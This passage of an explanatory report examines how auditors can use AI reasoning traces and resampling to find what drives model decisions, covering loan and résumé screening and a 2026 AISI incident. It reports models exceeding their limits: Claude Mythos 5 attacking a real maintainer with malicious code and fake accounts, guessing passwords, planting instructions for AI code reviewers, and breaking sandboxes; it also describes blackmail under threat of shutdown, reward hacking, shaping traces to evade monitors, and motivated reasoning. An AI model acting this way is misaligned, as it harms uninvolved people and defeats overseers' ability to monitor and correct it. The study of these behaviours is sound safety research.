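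Traces have also exposed misconduct on tasks where models may not have needed to write out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking when it read the traces of one of OpenAI's leading models during training. These findings are compatible with the hint results, because one incriminating sentence is enough to start an investigation even if the trace leaves out other influences.

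Korbak and colleagues state most of this argument's limits. The argument guarantees that some of the reasoning appears, but the incriminating part could still be missing. Some harmful acts also take little reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on security tests, and that some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated.

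Models are also quickly getting better at solving problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

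Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning traces. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's tests with traces of about 1,000 tokens, in which models received instructions to alter their reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. Because the models were told to do this, the figures don't measure how often they would do it unprompted. Models in AISI's tests struggled to keep up this control over tens of thousands of words, and thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon could often defeat monitoring but did worse on hard tasks when it tried. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

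So the case for reading traces is strongest for long, difficult tasks, where it still holds to a considerable degree. It is much weaker for audits of loan decisions. A current model could accept or refuse an ordinary application without writing out any reasoning, so the trace need not include the real reason.

### Visible, faithful and useful to a monitor

Li and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from visibility and monitorability, which people often confuse with it. A trace is visible if someone can read it. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, reading the trace or the output, detects it more accurately than a simple baseline. Their two experiments show why evidence for one of these properties cannot be used as evidence for another.

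In the first, three models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It chose the right grade for 42% of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's analyses. Always choosing the most common grade would have been right for 53%. Across the three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. All three jury models accepted the false claim that null characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so this cannot happen.

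Two people graded the same model's analyses from the same material and agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either, so the material contained information that the jury failed to use. The researchers also found some evidence that the stated reasoning mattered inside the model. Suppressing an internal signal linked to finding flaws changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11. A monitor's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the trace is unfaithful.

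The second experiment used professor hints like the one about Jerusalem. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 selected cases. But every changed case ended in the hinted answer, so a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. About 73% of the traces mentioned the professor. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model through which the hint influenced the answer all failed. The monitor's perfect score therefore does not show whether the traces were faithful, or even whether they helped it classify the cases.

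Seeing a reasoning trace can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's violations. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI has not explained the increase or said how many records were involved. One guess is that a persuasive justification in the trace misled the monitor.

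### What an auditor can do with a trace

An auditor who can see the raw trace can establish what the model wrote in that run. The auditor can check its steps against the application, such as by looking up an income figure, and may find improper reasoning stated openly. Neither use requires the trace to be faithful. With only a summary, the auditor can still check its claims against the application but can't attribute its wording to the model's reasoning.

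A monitor that reads reasoning traces can search thousands of runs and flag the few that deserve a closer look, if its success rate has been tested. The test has to involve the behaviour in question, on cases similar to those in use, and it should compare the monitor with one that sees only the outputs. Even then, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a run was free of the behaviour, particularly if the developer may have penalised the model in training for what its reasoning said.

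The auditor needs evidence that the trace is faithful before telling an applicant why the model refused the loan. Li and colleagues suggest that anyone making such a claim should list each link it depends on and say whether it is tested or assumed. In their example of a university's tutoring assistant, the evidence supports using a monitor to flag answers swayed by a false authority, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

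Jia and colleagues make the requirement more exact with three conditions:

- The trace is sufficient if someone who read only the trace could predict the decision.
- It is complete if, for a reader who already has the trace, the application adds nothing that helps predict the decision. In the notation of information theory, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, where $P$ is the prompt, $A$ the answer and $C$ the trace.
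- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the decision.

A bank that runs its own model could test whether a trace leaves out the influence of an applicant's postcode by changing the postcode, keeping the trace word for word, and generating the decision many times. If refusals fall, the postcode affects the decision without going through the trace. If they don't, the postcode may still have influenced which trace the model wrote, so the bank would also need to change the postcode and rerun the model from the start. A bank that rents a model and receives only summaries can run only the second test, because it has no trace to hold fixed.

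## Résumé screening: measuring reasons over many continuations

A candidate's name can influence a model's hiring decision without appearing in the trace as a reason. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models the same résumés under names suggesting the candidate was Black or white and male or female. With short prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed almost all bias. But when they added realistic details, such as the employer's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

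The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the implied race or gender changed. Comparing names therefore shows that the name affects the decision, but not how it affects the reasoning.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues argue that one trace is not enough to identify what caused a decision, because the model could have written many others. If a sentence in a trace says that a candidate is too senior and the trace ends in a rejection, the model might have rejected the candidate without that sentence too. They therefore use resampling to compare the decisions with and without it.

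### How resampling measures a sentence

The measure comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. It has four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and generate 100 continuations. Each one begins with whatever sentence the model now writes in its place.
2. Keep the sentence and generate 100 continuations from the point just after it.
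3. From the first set, discard every continuation whose new sentence means much the same as the original, as judged by embeddings. If the model replaces "he's too senior" with "he may be overqualified", the idea is still there.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The result is the sentence's importance:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

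Here $S$ is the sentence, $T$ is its replacement, $A'$ is the answer when the replacement has a different meaning, and $A$ is the answer when the sentence stays. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between each possible answer's two probabilities, weighted by the answer's probability in the first set. It is zero when the two sets are identical.

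Suppose the model offers an interview in 60% of continuations with the sentence and 40% without it. The importance is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.081$$

If the rate without the sentence were 55%, the importance would be about 0.005. A quarter of the shift gives about a sixteenth of the divergence, so a small shift can look even smaller than it is. The divergence also doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt the candidate. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference between the two percentages is easier to interpret.

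Stopping the trace after each sentence and making the model answer at once takes less compute, but it can miss sentences whose effect comes later. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' maths problems, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 takes three bits (110) and the other four digits take four each. The trace was heading for 20, which counts four bits for every digit, until sentence 13 began a conversion to decimal. After that sentence, many more continuations reached 19. An immediate answer after sentence 13 would not have shown this effect, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

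Across 20 such traces, Bogdan and colleagues found that plans and changes of mind affected the answer more than calculations did. The calculations often followed from a plan the model had already written. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 continuations are left after the third step.

### Removing an idea that comes back

Traces repeat ideas, so if an auditor removes "he's too senior" from the fifth sentence, the model may write it again in the ninth. The decision may then hardly change even though the idea matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that altered one step at a time, where the model could still recover the right answer from the other steps.

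Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea repeatedly. They search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If that sentence is close enough, they cut the text there and generate the rest again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They then recalculate the importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

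The researchers applied this method to the blackmail scenario, in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5 pm. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision near 50%. Sentences that planned the threat were more important. Before the repeated removal, all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important.

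The high score for plans is less informative than it looks, because a continuation that never includes a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. Selecting those continuations almost guarantees a large effect. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, and a second test supports it, since inserting self-preservation sentences into traces also had almost no effect.

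Even so, the prospect of being wiped may have influenced the models. The planned wipe was in the emails in every run, whether or not a trace mentioned survival. Testing this would require removing it from the emails and rerunning the models from the start. Macar and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than definitive.

The researchers also tested a shortcut, editing the trace by hand. To discourage blackmail, they inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, but these mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked ones with the same meanings. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Immediately after the insertion, the model carried on as before in 24.5% of cases with handwritten sentences and 11.4% with sentences it had generated. An auditor who tests a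 reason by rewriting the trace by hand could therefore underestimate how much that reason matters. This may depend on the task, because in maths problems the model carried on as before less often after handwritten sentences (9.2%) than after its own (32.3%).

### What changed the interview decision

Macar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and prompts from Karvonen and Marks. The task was to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and chose eight prompts, each with a different résumé, for which the decision varied. On average, 46% of runs ended in a decision to interview. Resampling needs this variation because no sentence can appear to change the decision if every continuation ends in the same one.

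Each résumé had four versions, which differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. With 500 traces per version, that made 16,000 traces. The researchers generated only one continuation from each sentence, not 100, and averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words before grouping the sentences, so that the groups would reflect content and not the candidate's gender. The effect of a group $C$ is

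$$\text{Effect}(C) = \text{average over } s_i \text{ in } C \text{ of } \big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1 \ldots s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1 \ldots s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

where $s_1 \ldots s_i$ is the trace up to and including sentence $i$. An effect of +5 points means that the model is 5 percentage points more likely to offer an interview just after writing the statement than just before.

This table shows some of the largest effects, using the paper's résumé numbers. The last column converts the paper's log ratios, assuming they are natural logarithms.

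| Statement | Résumé | Change in chance of an interview | Frequency for Black women relative to white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | 7 | +7.5 points | 21% higher |
| The same statement | 73 | +6.2 | 16% higher |
| The same statement | 61 | +5.4 | 24% higher |
| "But the question is whether to interview." | 13 | +4.9 | 13% lower |
| "So maybe he's too senior." | 13 | −2.7 | 8% higher |
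| "He's a Managing Member and CTO." | 69 | −3.4 | 11% lower |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | 73 | −5.9 | 28% higher |

The reminder that the decision is only about an interview raised the candidate's chances on all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. Macar and colleagues suggest that the reminder lowers the standard, since an interview is a smaller commitment than a job. Relevant experience also tended to help, while seniority and information irrelevant to the job, such as a second language, often hurt.

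Many of the smaller effects could be due to chance. Each comparison uses single yes-or-no outcomes, so the average for a statement that appears 1,000 times has a typical error of up to about 2 percentage points. Picking the largest effects from a long list also tends to exaggerate them. The interview reminder is better supported because its effect was positive every time.

One result seems to contradict the rest. The sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four résumés, although the paper names overqualification as a common reason for rejection. This could be random variation, or it could arise because the measure compares the sentence with what the model would otherwise have written. After several sentences about a candidate's seniority, the chance of an interview may already have fallen, and a tentative "maybe" could be milder than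 the alternatives. In that case, the positive effect wouldn't mean that being overqualified helps.

The same comparison helps an auditor avoid mistaking a conclusion for a cause. Of the traces that contain "Therefore, the answer is no", 99% end in a rejection. An auditor who counted which statements accompany rejections would rank this one near the top, but its measured effect is tiny because earlier sentences have already determined the outcome.

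### How the name changed the reasons

The researchers then compared Black women with white men, the two groups whose interview rates differed most. Statements that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often for Black women, which matches the direction of the bias. The correlation was only 0.25, so a statement's effect accounts for about 6% of the variation in these frequency differences. There were clear exceptions, such as the comment about being bilingual, which lowered the chance of an interview more than any other statement in the table but appeared more often for Black women.

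A separate analysis estimated how much of the name's influence went through the statements. It predicted each decision from the candidate's name and the groups of statements that appeared in the trace. On average, the statements accounted for 77.5% of the gap between the two groups of candidates. If the interview rates were 50% and 40%, for example, about 7.75 of the 10 points would be associated with differences in what the model wrote. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

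This part of the study used no resampling, so it shows an association but doesn't establish causation. Any group of statements that announced the decision would also inflate the percentage, because they predict the outcome almost perfectly. But if most of the influence goes through the text, an auditor can find evidence of it there even if no trace mentions race or gender.

The evidence appears only in comparisons of many traces. Suppose a helpful statement appeared in 50% of the traces for white men and 60% of those for Black women. It would be an ordinary, relevant reason in each trace where it appeared, and someone who read one trace from each group could not detect the difference in frequency.

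### Copying reasoning into a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues tested more directly whether a hidden influence passes through the text. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer multiple-choice questions with and without a professor's hint, and selected 40 where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, then did the same with its first two sentences, its first three, and so on.

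The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less frequent in traces written under a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. On this view, the trace is real but biased reasoning, not a justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

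The blogger intentionallydense, in *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, reanalysed 28 of the questions and repeated the experiment with two smaller models. These are the rates of the hinted answer before any copying and with the whole trace copied:

| Model | Nothing copied | Whole trace copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B (original data) | 30% | 99% |
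| DeepSeek 1.5B | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31% | 77% |

The final figures are weak evidence of a subtle bias, because a complete trace has usually reached its conclusion. The gradual rise before that is more informative. The blogger also copied traces that led to the correct answer, and the smaller models followed those about as readily. So these smaller models tend to continue in whatever direction the text is already going, whether or not a hint set that direction. The blogger also found duplicates in the original data, which listed 47 problems but only 38 different questions.

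An auditor could do the same with candidates' names, just as a bank could keep a trace fixed and change only the postcode.

### When the answer settles

Researchers also use continuations to find out when a model settles on an answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025), an early version of this method, continued maths traces from each intermediate step and collected the answers. The most common answer was right more often than the original trace's final answer, with gains of up to 13% on one set of competition problems. In some cases, the model reached the right answer from most of the intermediate steps, but the original run went wrong near the end.

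In September 2026, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues published answer-distribution trajectories, which track each answer's probability using 16 continuations after every 16 tokens of a trace. In some correct runs, the right answer stops being the most probable for a while, then becomes the most probable again. Other runs, which the researchers call "fragile success", end with the right answer although another answer was more probable at the end of the trace. An auditor who checked only the answer would find nothing wrong, but most reruns from the end of that trace might give a wrong answer.

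Traces from the same model on the same set of problems also varied widely in how far through the trace the answer settled. The standard deviation was 32% of the trace's length, compared with 16% across the averages for different models. One trace is therefore a poor guide to how a model usually reaches its answers.

Each probability is estimated from only 16 continuations, so its typical error is up to 12.5 percentage points. Some of the apparent changes of lead are therefore probably sampling error, as in the small samples of *Forking Fast*.

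Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the trace ends. Later steps don't change its probability, and stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. If a reason for rejecting a candidate first appears after the decision has settled, it is unlikely to have caused the rejection. But the researchers measured the answer's probability after each step instead of generating the rest of the trace. Like the forced answers in the base-16 problem, this method could miss a plan that affects the answer only later.

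### Using resampling in an audit

Fully analyzing one trace takes a lot of compute. A trace with 100 sentences needs 10,000 generations at 100 continuations per sentence. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so at the same rate each would need about 14,400 continuations. If those averaged half the trace's length, they would total about 30 million tokens. Doubling a trace's length roughly quadruples the number of tokens, because there are twice as many continuations and each is about twice as long.

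The résumé study reduced the computation needed for each trace by generating one continuation per sentence and combining results across traces. This shows the effect of a kind of statement, but not of a particular sentence in a particular trace. *Global CoT Analysis* tried to avoid new continuations by comparing an unfinished trace with 1,000 stored ones for the same prompt. It predicted imperfectly whether the answer would be correct, and guessing 50% every time beat several of the simpler methods it tested. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a system as it runs. An employer could use resampling to audit a screening system from time to time, but it would hardly be practical for checking every application.

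The auditor also needs the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. An employer that runs an open-weight model has both. One that receives only summaries can compare decisions under different names but cannot resample a trace.

Even with full access, resampling can measure what affects decisions over many runs, but it can't establish what caused one past decision. Suppose a rejected candidate's trace includes "he's too senior", and the model rejects the candidate in 80% of continuations with that idea and 60% without it. Without the idea, 100 runs would end in 60 rejections and 40 interviews instead of 80 rejections and 20 interviews. The idea therefore made the difference in at least 20 of the 80 rejections and at most 40, or between 25% and 50%. More continuations would not narrow that range or show whether the idea made the difference in this candidate's rejection.

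## The July 2026 AISI incident: investigating one run by repeating it

In July 2026, AISI had a record of one run and wanted to know why the model had acted as it did. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

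### How much the runs varied

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, the model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs.

The nine runs also differed from each other, and the most serious sequence occurred in only one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in six of the other eight, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers.

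Nine out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35% if the runs had been independent repeats of one task, but the task varied. AISI used two simulated networks, and some prompts mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in 10 runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them, a separate count from the nine above. The faulty prompts don't explain all of the model's unsanctioned actions, because it also took some in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

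The runs weren't independent either, because some changed the conditions for later ones. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### Continuing the recorded run

Repeating the task on the live internet could have put the same people at risk, so both Anthropic and AISI restarted the model partway through the recorded run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) continued the transcript from a chosen point, much as the résumé study did. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of continuations, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore the likely outcome for Mythos 5 from that point on.

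According to XenoSpectrum, the model attacked less often when it recognised the harm early, but it almost never stopped an attack it had begun. The lower attack rate doesn't prove that recognising harm prevents attacks, because runs that were already less likely to end in an attack might also be more likely to mention harm.

AISI's researchers also changed how the situation was described to the model. When a task produces more text than a model can take in, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary at the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. The model's summary called real people "personas", so the researchers replaced this and other misleading words with neutral ones. They also prepared 16 edits that made the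 true situation clearer. For example, one added that the model was on the live internet, and another that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

They used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access generated fake results for its commands. In others, they asked the model a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran 25 continuations of the first kind at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16, for a total of 225 per model. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

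The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. With about four edits, it began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although with so few runs the true rate could be as low as 89%. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

These results suggest to an auditor that mistaking the maintainer for a simulated character was not Mythos 5's only reason for attacking. If it had been, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks, but the correction had no visible effect. A direct prohibition had a large effect.

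The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, although with notes that it would not help solve the challenge, and a model may treat a plan in its own notes as something to carry out. The experiment therefore shows that these facts did not stop an attack already under way, but they might have stopped the model from planning one.

The correction also seems to have worn off. For the 25 runs with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain the change. In 18 runs, Claude Opus 5 judged that the results of the model's commands were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged them neutral in six runs and supportive of a link in one. The false belief may have come back and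 driven the later steps, but that would not explain why the model kept going at the start, when it usually answered that a real person would be harmed.

However, these answers came from separate generations. They show how Mythos 5 responds to a question after reading the same summary, and the question itself may prompt the model to consider harm, which an attacking run may never have done. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Of the seven models in the main comparison, six frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear for only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

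### Bad reasons for calling a person simulated

The original trace contains support for almost any account of what Mythos 5 believed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation. It eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine" while continuing the attack. In August, AISI described its evidence about what the model believed as mixed.

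To study the reasoning more systematically, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. Opus 5 then checked each answer for them. These are some of the arguments that Mythos 5 gave:

| Argument that the maintainer is simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many human developers use Claude to write code |
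| The maintainer's profile invites contributions | 49% | So do the profiles of many real developers |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the project is the solution |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments per answer than any other model tested. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on whether those conclusions would let it finish the task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded such reasoning when it led to completed tasks, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

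Part of their case for bias is that all 15 arguments favour the same conclusion. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The maintainer was real, so good arguments were available for the right conclusion, and even a careless but unbiased model might produce most of its bad arguments for the wrong one. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did, and made them more often as its attack progressed.

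The models gave these arguments in answer to a direct question, though a preliminary look at the traces behind those answers found similar arguments. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the remaining runs, an auditor has no stated reason to examine.

Summaries could have misled an auditor even further. Obsolete quotes a refusal in the recorded reasoning to engage with plans to deceive maintainers, which begins "I can't help with this line of thinking". AISI interprets this as a refusal by the model that summarised the trace, not by Mythos 5. In AISI's replications with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of transcripts contained such refusals, depending on the model. Someone with only the summary might conclude that Mythos 5 had objected to its own attack. AISI's researchers could avoid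 this mistake because they had the full traces.

In some earlier incidents, Claude models had attacked real systems during other tests. In July, Anthropic based its explanation of those incidents partly on what the models wrote about their situation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic's later admission that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' writing alone. The company's September analysis also used resampling, separate questions and measurements of the models' internal activity.

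### How the starting point shapes the rate

AISI also wanted to know whether other models would behave like this in other situations. It created 100 simulated security challenges, each of which began with a summary of many failed attempts, and ran Mythos 5 five times on each. The model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. That adds another figure to several that differ widely:

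| Where the runs started | What counted | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the original task | Any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Chosen point in the recorded run | Beginning the attack | 83% |
| Edited summary, attack under way | Completing, attempting or preparing a harmful action | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| The same summary with "DO NOT ATTACK" | The same | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| 100 new challenges after failed attempts | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% |

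These rates describe continuations from a situation that investigators chose because an attack followed it in the original run, so they don't measure how often the model attacks people in general. If one run in twenty reached such a situation (an invented figure), an 83% attack rate from there would add only about 4 percentage points to the rate from the beginning. To find out what brought the original run to that point, investigators would have to restart it from earlier and earlier points and look for a jump in the attack rate. Even then, as with the rejected job candidate, they could not establish what caused the attack in that one run.

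An auditor's impression of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, would depend heavily on which test they saw. The model tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs on AISI's new challenges. But when AISI placed it in the middle of the original attack, it frequently continued the attack. In a different simulation by Anthropic, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

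The runs without an attack need checking too. On the new challenges, Mythos 5's main stated reason for not completing an attack was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, while Opus 5's was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Runs of both kinds count as "no attack", but only Opus 5's reason suggests restraint. Mythos 5 might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

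### When the model suspects a test

An auditor can learn about real use from repeated runs only if the model behaves the same way in both. If the model infers that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack more readily because nobody would be hurt, which makes the test overestimate the danger. It may instead hold back if it infers that someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended and respects its limits), and the test then underestimates the danger.

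GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first problem. In 89% of runs on the new challenges, it wrote in its traces that the results of its commands were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident because it so often suspected it was in a simulation. It still aimed the code at targets outside its instructions, but the 32% rate might have been different on the real internet.

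The second problem is that newer Claude models may only have appeared to improve. On the new challenges, Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, and in the replications of the incident it never continued the attack. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to such improvements. But AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. On the new challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its traces, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

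Both explanations could be partly right, and the available results can't separate them because the two changes happened together. The same problem affects a test Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain a model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

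It is becoming impractical to separate the explanations by looking only at runs in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would contain about 12 without suspicion. If none of the 12 ended in an attack, the true attack rate in such runs could still be as high as 22%. Collecting 300 runs without suspicion would take about 7,500 runs in total, and in some of those 300 the model might suspect a test without writing it down.

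An attack in a test is therefore more informative than the absence of one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real person. Models sometimes reason this way in ordinary work too, and OpenAI found signs of it in 0.76% of its internal use of coding agents.

Reviewing records of what models have already done avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to stage a situation that the model might recognize as staged. In its September assessment of the earlier incidents, Anthropic searched a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. But a reviewing model can accept the same bad arguments as the model it reviews. According to Järviniemi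 and colleagues, Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of those incidents, because the invalid reasoning in the transcript made the attack look justified.

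## A refused loan: what the law requires a lender to explain

A lender that refuses someone a loan may have a legal duty to explain why, whereas AISI chose to investigate Mythos 5's attack. Suppose a bank's software gives a language model an application for a personal loan and the bank's lending policy. The model writes a reasoning trace and recommends refusal because the applicant's income is too low. The bank refuses the loan and gives that reason in its letter. When the applicant complains, the bank reruns the model on the same application. The model recommends refusal again, but now because of the applicant's credit history. The bank has to work out whether its letter was accurate.

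### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles people to know why a lender turned them down. The lender's statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender has to give only the principal reasons, but it can't just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low.

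Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank's letter could therefore be a single line about income, if income was the only principal reason.

The commentary also describes how to choose the reasons when a points-based scoring system makes the decision. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

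| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 25 | 16 |
| Credit history | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 20 | 21 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, with a shortfall of 13 points against 3 for credit history. Credit history is the main reason under the second, with a shortfall of 9 points against 4 for income. So Regulation B already allows one refusal to have more than one correct main reason, even when nothing in the system is random. But the lender can calculate both answers from the points that produced the decision, and anyone can check them.

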